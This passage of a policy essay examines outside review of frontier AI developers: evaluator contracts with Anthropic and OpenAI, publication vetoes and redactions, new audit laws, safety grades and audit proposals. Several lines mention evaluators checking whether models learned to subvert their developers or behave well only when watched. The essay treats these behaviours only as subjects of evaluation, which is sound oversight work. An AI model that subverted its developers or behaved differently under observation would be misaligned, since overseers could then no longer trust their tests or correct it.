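Review also leaves obvious gaps. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* compared 446 reports of randomised trials before and after review. The average number of sentences acknowledging a limitation rose from 2.48 to 3.87. But 202 of the manuscripts mentioned no limitations before review, and only 63 of those did afterwards. Another eight lost the only ones they had, so about a third of the published papers mentioned none.

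### Better text and better action

All these studies score documents. They support the claim that review improves a text modestly, by an amount that depends on the reviewers, but they do not test whether it improves what people do afterwards, such as running a missing analysis, repeating a flawed experiment or designing the next trial better.

*Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* tracked how authors responded to reviewers' comments on manuscripts that were accepted. They made a change in response to 82% of the comments that called for a reply. They fixed all 28 problems with the reporting of statistics and responded to 36 of 37 requests to discuss limitations. They made changes less often when reviewers identified a problem with the method (16 of 31 cases) or asked for additional or alternative analyses (16 of 43). In the remaining cases, they usually justified their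 original choice. Some of those justifications must have been right, since reviewers make mistakes. It is also usually too late to change the method of a finished study, so some of the 16 changes made in response to criticism of the method may only have been better explanations.

In METR's issue counts, too, most of the withdrawn objections were about wording and most of the remaining ones were about tests. In both settings, reviewers see the work after it is done, when rewriting a sentence is much easier than repeating an experiment.

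In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tried to intervene earlier in the research process by making registration before the start of a trial a condition of publication. Nelson, Tse and colleagues, in *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, checked 434 trial reports from 2024 and found a registration number in 82.7%. In a random subset of 100 reports with a number, 23 were of trials registered late, and 25 of the 135 main outcomes did not match the registry. The results were similar ten years earlier.

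Nelson and colleagues give no figures from before 2004, so their study cannot show how much the rule achieved. Compliance evidently falls well short of complete. But a rule that got most researchers to register their trials would have changed what they do as well as what they write. Registration also helps critics. Of COMPare's 67 trials, 38 had no public protocol from before the trial, so the registry was the only public record of what the researchers had planned.

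### What editors can do that AI evaluators cannot

Editors can refuse to publish a paper, so authors who want to appear in a good journal have a strong reason to satisfy its reviewers. The registration rule depends on the same threat. Editors lose most of that power once the paper is published. COMPare's 58 letters led to one correction, whereas the authors who needed a journal's approval made changes in response to four fifths of the reviewers' comments. The comparison is rough, because many of those comments asked for small changes in wording and a public correction is embarrassing.

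No outside reviewer can stop a company from publishing a blog post, system card or risk report. Anthropic can publish a draft despite METR's objections, and if METR objects after publication, it is in much the same position as COMPare. An evaluator without the power to hold up a document may therefore achieve less than peer review does.

In other ways the journal studies may underestimate what AI evaluators can do. Peer reviewers normally see the paper but not the underlying data, and Fletcher and Fletcher write that reviewers usually give no protection against careless or fraudulent data collection. METR could question Anthropic, which is how the wrong answer about training came to light.

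Journals usually ask two reviewers to assess a manuscript, and studies show that the reviewers generally disagree. Fletcher and Fletcher calculate that at least six reviewers would all have to agree for their votes to be statistically meaningful. They don't regard disagreement as a fault, because an expert on heart failure and an expert on trial design should notice different things. But each of the AI safety documents discussed so far had only one review team, with the partial exception of Anthropic's risk reports, and a second team might well have raised different objections.

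AI companies could copy trial registration without giving anyone a veto. Before testing a model, a company would publish a dated list of the tests it planned to run and the results it would consider dangerous. METR's request that Anthropic predict its models' performance in advance was a step in this direction. Anthropic could still have contacted the five employees whose survey answers worried it, but a registered plan would have shown whether it had intended to contact only them. Outsiders could then compare the system card with the list in a few hours, as COMPare did with clinical trials, without the company's permission or inside access. COMPare's results suggest that many system cards would not match their lists.

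## Contracts that decide what evaluators see and publish

COMPare needed only public documents, but an evaluator who wants to read a company's training records or question its staff has to sign an agreement first. The agreement determines what the evaluator sees and how much of it the public learns. It also affects the company's reply, because companies face little pressure to answer unpublished findings. For example, when OpenAI replied to criticism of its monitoring system, it only had to address the evaluators' short public summary.

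### The power to stop a report

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts. One allows evaluators to use their results in research or academic work only if they submit the text first and OpenAI approves it in writing. It also treats anything they discover by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator who signed it would need permission to tell readers about these terms. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its reasons for refusing approval to those two.

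Anthropic had a similar power in March 2026, when METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto the whole review and explained that the process was still a pilot. Anthropic did not use the veto. The only redaction was to a minor objection, which METR reworded to reveal less about how training had changed between two models. Even when a veto goes unused, a reviewer may soften a draft to avoid one, and readers would have no way of noticing. Nothing suggests that METR did this, but it said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

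In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

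On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of evaluator. According to Reuters, those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, adds access much like an employee's. Anthropic can still require redactions in the upper two tiers, but evaluators can dispute them publicly as long as they don't reveal what was removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, for METR, the redactions must fall into narrow categories defined in advance.

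Even a narrow category of commercially sensitive information can cover the most important evidence. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but left out most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR had started that work in August, so an older agreement may have applied. But Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and any such estimate has to use information about both.

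### Access to documents and staff

External evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so the details depend on each agreement.

Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. They cannot see customer data, details of model architecture or legally privileged information. The exclusion of privileged information could matter a great deal after an accident, because a company can run its investigation through its lawyers. OpenAI's lawyers, for instance, hired CrowdStrike to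 check OpenAI's findings about the Hugging Face breach. If Anthropic did the same, METR might not see the most detailed account of what went wrong.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators and gave each a defined task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and a longer post by Mowshowitz describe the terms:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It chooses its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey.
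- Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

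The limit on Transluce would matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach, because one of the models involved was a research model OpenAI never intended to release. Under the same terms, an evaluator who found a warning sign in that model before the breach could have told OpenAI but not the public.

Apollo's rules on talking to staff are the most detailed. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to an employee unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

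Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the tool's records, it can report it. If OpenAI withheld those records, Apollo would have to ask it for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule sensibly guards against employees' mistakes and rumours, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears an uncomfortable fact supported only by an employee's word.

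| Agreement | What evaluators see | Can the company stop publication? | Can evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review for Anthropic, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to questions | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Material for a narrow review | Yes | Not announced |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information | No, but it can redact | Yes, and dispute them |
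| Anthropic's top tier (METR) | Access much like an employee's | No, but it can redact | Yes, and dispute them |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Code, internal documents, some staff | It could redact the agreed summary | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Material on four claims, approved staff | No, but it can redact | Yes, and explain their effect |

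### Why disclosing redactions matters

METR's March review shows that an evaluator can assess redactions in some detail without revealing secrets. Anthropic had removed five passages from its public report, labelling four as intellectual property and one as a public safety matter. METR judged whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any of the missing text affected its disagreements with Anthropic. It thought all five redactions were reasonable overall, but wrote that one of the four passages labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

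A report can also disclose in one sentence whether important material was redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. METR and Redwood could not include such a statement for their pilot at OpenAI that summer. They said they expected greater transparency in future, and Apollo's terms suggest that OpenAI has moved in that direction. Under those terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

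### Altman's promise

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Critics say the November agreements provide much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the evaluations' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

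Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said the company was backing away from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why those conversations were happening, given Altman's commitment. Fired employees may be biased against the company, but their complaint matches the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published. Mowshowitz writes that the ostensible reason for the firings was improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make the remaining staff more cautious about talking to evaluators.

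OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. It also pointed to the attestation process. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims.

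OpenAI could reasonably argue that a focused study of one training run will discover more than six people moving freely around the company. Apollo will be able to query versions of a model saved during training and read its reasoning, which few outsiders have ever been able to do. But OpenAI didn't explain in its reply why it offered less than Altman had promised. The lack of an industry standard didn't prevent Anthropic from giving METR employee-like access a month earlier. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge in its announcement. It cited its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that promises independent evaluation without saying how it should work.

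### Trade secrets

The companies' main worry is that evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals. Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban evidently does not apply to whole organisations. An organisation-wide ban would have left companies with few qualified evaluators and made it harder to compare companies, as METR's four-company report did.

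Developers have some reason to worry that evaluators will leak confidential information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits access to a small group within the organisation (METR, 2026). But its own list of updates includes two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they did not get any sensitive information. Channel NewsAsia reported that, for the monitoring pilot, OpenAI had researchers from METR and Redwood use OpenAI devices that never left the building, and had someone accompany them on site.

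Controls like these address leaks directly. A publication veto does little to prevent them, because someone who wants to pass secrets to a rival doesn't need to publish a report. The company can redact any secrets in the report itself. A veto also lets it suppress conclusions that contain no secrets, which is hard to justify on security grounds. Anthropic says it keeps approval rights over new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. Checking the reports for factual errors would serve the same purpose, and it doesn't require the power to block publication.

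On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its tiers, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's agreement largely meets the openness condition, but OpenAI's approved list falls short of private interviews.

### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and have mostly chosen credible ones. But experts who spoke to Reuters worried that evaluators who depend on access will be careful not to lose it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their access "comes at a cost". Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review, so SecureBio is reviewing the company that will decide whether it moves up an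 access tier. Anthropic could reduce the pressure by publishing the criteria for each tier in advance and explaining any refusal.

Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR depends on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to lose a client. OpenAI offers all its evaluators payment or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. That removes the most direct incentive for bias, but in Moore and colleagues' experiment, agents paid a flat fee also favoured their own side.

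*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 200 researchers, sets a stricter standard. It says developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it. Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consultancy Accenture, so whether it qualifies depends on how much other work Accenture does with Anthropic. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work. He also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining suggests independence, but Goodfire still has reasons to stay on good terms with a company that might want to buy it.

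### Six people for a whole company

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He predicts that METR's six-person team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable.

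METR's earlier work gives a rough idea of what six people could do. Its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Six people working 46 weeks a year could complete about ten projects of that size if they did nothing else. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, so METR could investigate two to five questions in depth for each one. That is far less than an audit of the company, but much more than a reader of the published reports can do. The choice of questions therefore matters as much as the size of the team, and METR would need to say which areas it had not examined.

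Closeness to staff may be a bigger problem than numbers. Embedded evaluators share an office with the people whose work they judge and rely on them to interpret the data. METR worked closely with two Anthropic employees on its speed-up estimate and still published a conclusion that the company had reason to dislike, but nobody can say whether more distant reviewers would have been harsher. Distance also has drawbacks. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had no such relationships to protect, but they had to guess what the company meant by "internal". Von Arx says that employees point out what evaluators are missing.

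Rotating the embedded staff, as bank supervisors do, would help, although each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems. METR could also have a colleague who has never worked at Anthropic challenge each draft. Having several evaluation teams at one company, as the open letter recommends, would add a further check if the teams can publish their disagreements with one another.

### No duty to reply

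The published terms don't require developers to answer an evaluator's findings in public, nor do they give the evaluator a right to review the answer. The full contracts are private, so one could contain such a clause, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced one. METR's October proposals, as Reuters summarised them, did not include one either.

Two existing terms come close. If Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to a fact, OpenAI must either confirm it or let Apollo report its refusal, but this covers only what employees said in conversation, not Apollo's conclusions. METR's right to publish assessments of Anthropic's practices is broader, and METR could use it to judge how Anthropic responds to criticism. But METR would have to choose to spend its limited time on that, and Anthropic could still say nothing.

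OpenAI gave an example of a full reply in 2025. It wanted to know whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to help with biological or cyber attacks. It asked outside evaluators, including METR, to review its method for estimating the worst case, and their recommendations changed the final tests. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. METR published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, so readers could compare the two accounts.

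OpenAI did this voluntarily, and the evaluators were commenting on a method it could still change, which made agreement easier. But a contract could require the same list after any review, with each finding, what the company did about it, and its reasons where it did nothing. The evaluator would then comment on each answer, under the same redaction rules as the original report. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting "production safeguards". If its agreement for the monitoring pilot had included such a clause, it would also have had to say what it did about the other weaknesses.

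## What pushes developers towards outside review or away from it

Evaluators have contracts only with companies that have agreed to a review, and companies with a lower chance of a bad finding are more likely to agree, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a company invites reviewers if the trust it would gain, plus the harm it would suffer by refusing, exceeds the chance of a bad finding times the damage from that finding. If the trust and the harm from refusing add up to 3 and the damage is 10, a company with a 10% chance of a bad finding expects to lose 1 and invites reviewers, while a company with a 60% chance expects to lose 6 and refuses.

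The break-even chance of a bad finding is 30%, so a company invites reviewers only if its chance is lower. If ten companies have chances of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, only the first three invite reviewers. Their average chance is 15%, while the average for all ten is 50%. Even if every published review were honest, voluntary reviews would make the industry look better than it is, because the companies most likely to do badly would be missing. METR's reviews are good evidence about Anthropic but poor evidence about developers that have not invited reviewers.

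Real companies don't decide this neatly. They may misjudge their chances, and a review that finds a fault early can prevent a bigger loss later. But the calculation helps to sort the pressures. Laws and public grades mostly make it worse for a company to refuse review, while lawsuits and nervous shareholders make a bad finding more damaging. A veto over publication reduces that damage, so a company is more willing to invite reviewers, but the public learns less.

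### What the laws require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a simple way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators for the models that pose the most serious risks. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code does not require them to respond publicly to evaluators' findings.

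California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. It does not require an outside audit, so a company can comply without responding to outside reviewers.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when it enacted a law requiring developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold,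 the first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so publication probably matters more than the fine.

Neither Levi and colleagues nor Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide to the same act, lists any duty to respond to the auditor's recommendations. A company could publish the report, do nothing about the recommendations, and receive the same ones from the next auditor.

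Sources disagree about whether New York requires audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes one compulsory audit there, when a developer first reaches a certain size, but Cooley treats Illinois as the only state with an audit requirement, as do Levi and colleagues.

In September California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate AI auditors instead of developers. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject matter at the company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must list remedies for each deficiency. But developers don't have to commission an audit, and the article mentions no duty to adopt the remedies.

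The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would go furthest. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, has the most detailed description of its tiers. Large developers would need annual audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. These verifiers would judge whether the framework, if fully followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptable.

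The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, still wants the government to have more ways to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This suggests that, under the bill, companies could leave a verifier's findings unanswered for a long time.

The bill would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office. It has not become law. In September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

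The White House Accord, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed on 29 September, is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

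Under the Accord, a committee of independent directors receives the auditor's reports and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. This duty to act is stronger than any in the American state laws, but the committee does not have to tell the public what the auditor found or what the company did.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside review | Duty to answer findings |
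|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, tied to the AI Act | Yes, with exceptions | Not in public |
| California SB 53 | In force | None | None |
| Illinois act | Signed, audits from 2028 | Annual audit | None in the law firms' summaries |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, rules due in 2027 | Optional | Auditor lists remedies |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Annual audit, plus licensed verifiers for the biggest developers | Too weak, according to Fathom |
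| White House Accord | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December | Yes, method unspecified | Board committee must see problems fixed, in private |

None of these measures matches the English duty to answer a coroner's report. The Illinois act would be the easiest to amend, because the auditor's recommendations will already be public.

### Public grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies whether or not they agree. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute collects public evidence and sends each company a survey, then seven outside experts assign grades. Six of the companies have received grades since the first edition in December 2024.

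| Company | December 2024 | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D- | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | No |

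All five companies that answered the survey in 2026 scored higher than all four that did not. They averaged 1.83 on a scale where a C is 2, and the others averaged 0.58. This is as expected if companies with more to lose from questions are less likely to answer them. But some of the gap comes from the survey itself, because answering it is one of the 37 indicators and the answers give the experts evidence they would otherwise lack. The gap between the lowest scorer that answered, Z.ai at 0.88, and the highest that did not, Alibaba Cloud at 0.87, is also tiny.

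Companies have said little about their grades. After the winter 2025 edition, Google DeepMind told Reuters that it would keep improving safety as its models advanced. xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Neither company addressed a particular grade or the evidence for it.

Between winter 2025 and July 2026, Meta's grade rose, four companies' grades fell and three stayed the same. Meta improved after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but several developers expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached, so the law explains the change at least as well as the grades do. The experts also found that, despite repeated public grading, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold.

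The companies could reasonably object to parts of the index. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so part of the grade reflects agreement with the institute's own campaign. Outsiders can't work out how much this affects the grades, because the experts choose their own weights for the indicators and their individual grades are confidential.

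The index is still useful because it is published every six months with much the same questions and specific recommendations. For instance, it recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. The next edition can record whether OpenAI did so, much as the NTSB keeps a recommendation open, although OpenAI has no duty to respond.

### Admissions and shareholders

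A company that commissions an audit ends up with a written record of its faults. Cooley warns clients that audit reports can become "roadmaps for regulators" and that their findings may be used as evidence in lawsuits and investigations. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one. Both suggestions are sensible, but either could keep the first honest account of a problem private.

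A company faces the greatest legal risk when it learns of a fault and does nothing. If a chatbot injures someone, the plaintiff can use an earlier audit report describing the fault to show that the company knew about it. Companies therefore have good reason to fix the faults auditors find, but also to avoid audits. OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach, some of which support California's suit against it, have probably reminded other companies' lawyers of the reason to avoid audits.

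Lawmakers can reduce this fear. In the United States, a person suing for damages over a plane crash may not use the NTSB's accident report as evidence, though the facts its investigators gathered can still be introduced in other ways. AI audits have no similar protection. SB 813 only makes the fact that a company had an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. Mondaq's article says the meaning is unclear but that courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If they do, they should also consider whether the company acted on the audit. Otherwise, a company could gain some protection by commissioning a report and ignoring it.

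From January 2027, Illinois will also prohibit material misstatements about catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. This should discourage outright falsehoods, but it may also encourage technically accurate wording like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2".

Shareholders create similar pressures on a larger scale. If a critical report lowered the share price of a hypothetical $500 billion company by 1%, its owners would lose $5 billion on paper, more than 1,600 times the largest Illinois fine. There is little evidence yet on how investors react to an evaluator's findings.

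Going public can also push developers towards outside review. American companies that sell shares can face lawsuits over material errors in their offering documents, so their lawyers want checked facts, and bad news that might emerge later is safer to disclose early. Anthropic's threshold statement appeared in such a document. Investors may ask for audits too. Mondaq's article advises them to follow up if a company has unresolved deficiencies or no audit record. Such questions make it harder for a developer to refuse an audit, and they may come before the Illinois audits, which are more than a year away.

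### Rivals and scarce reviewers

Review takes staff time and can delay a release, so a company that accepts it when its rivals don't may fall behind them. The July 2026 index reports that some companies cited their competitors when they weakened their promises to pause. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues that published reviews could help with this problem. Some companies define acceptable risk by comparison with what rivals release, so each would benefit from evidence that the others keep their safety promises. This works only if the rivals are reviewed too, which is an argument for making reviews compulsory.

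Companies could also agree on common standards themselves. The Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that this may raise antitrust concerns and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A company that doesn't want to agree on safety standards with its rivals can point to this real legal risk. Congress or a regulator could remove that excuse by setting the common standard itself.

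Outside review costs small developers proportionally more, because some expenses, such as negotiating terms and preparing documents, are the same whatever the company's size. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews may be too costly for small developers, and the FRONTIER Act's tiers would exempt them from review by licensed verifiers. The newsletter on the bill raises a different concern, that too few verifiers will qualify, leaving developers to wait months for an appointment, and that the shortage will protect established companies. The bill partly provides for this by requiring a yearly government study of the market for verifiers.

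Reviewers are already scarce. The Accord's six signatories gave themselves four weeks to find auditors, and few organisations have reviewed a frontier developer in depth. Homewood and colleagues suggest using accounting, consulting, law or security firms, evaluators, or a mixture. An accounting firm can check whether staff followed a procedure, but it would need specialists to judge whether a test would catch a model that behaves well only when watched. The shortage is therefore worst for the questions behind most of METR's remaining objections.

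If companies rush to find auditors, they might sign six contracts and get very little auditing. The rush would also give the few experienced evaluators more bargaining power, since companies would need them and they could refuse bad terms. METR or Apollo could use that power to demand a right to review the company's replies, but they may choose not to.

### The auditing proposals

Brundage and colleagues published the most complete plan for auditing developers in January 2026. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. The plan's audit levels depend on how much the auditor must take on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice. At level 2, which the paper recommends that the leading companies adopt soon,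 auditors see more private information and depend less on the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

Homewood and colleagues propose a narrower kind of review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. In the cheapest version, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts whenever the company chooses, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts examine internal systems every 12 months, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain releases until it complies in key areas. The Accord specifies no method, so its signatories are free to choose a review much closer to the cheapest version.

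Critics raise three main objections to audits of this kind.

**False assurance.** People may trust a company more than the audit justifies. Suppose, in another invented example, that one company in ten hides a serious problem. If an audit detects 30% of such problems and never raises a false alarm, a company that passes still has about a 7% chance of hiding one. If the audit detects 90%, the chance is about 1%. In either case, the company could say it had passed an independent audit. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its level of assurance. They also want each finding to carry conditions, such as the version of the model it covers, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. This should help careful readers, though a company's press release may leave out the level of assurance.

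Nobody knows the real rates at which auditors detect faults. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors want them to. One way to estimate the rates would be to plant known faults in a company's documents or systems and count how many the auditors find.

A compliance audit checks whether a company kept its promises, so a company with vague promises passes easily, and a company that has dropped its promise to pause can't be faulted for failing to pause. This is a practical problem, since the July 2026 index found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. Auditors could judge whether the framework is adequate, as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would for the biggest developers. But TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to the Illinois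 act because auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", and judging adequacy is more subjective than checking compliance.

A useful audit probably requires some subjective judgment. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures, and would set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, with power to withdraw accreditation. To stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, they propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want governments to require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses. That would increase what a company gains by inviting review. If the gain were large enough, it could persuade the company with a 60% chance in the opening calculation.

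Employees may stop writing down doubts if they expect an auditor, and later perhaps a court, to read them. Homewood and colleagues list this as a risk but argue that it is not unique to AI and that practices from other industries can reduce it. They also cite research which found that employees sometimes tell reviewers about failures they have not reported to senior management.

One of their suggestions for reducing the burden of reviews is that the company appoint a liaison to organise the reviewer's contact with staff. This would save time but might make self-censorship worse, because an employee with a complaint about management may not want to go through someone management appointed. Reviewers could use a liaison to schedule meetings and collect documents, while keeping a private channel open for anyone who wants to talk to them directly. The Illinois act will require large developers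 to have an anonymous internal reporting process, but those complaints go to the company, not the auditor.
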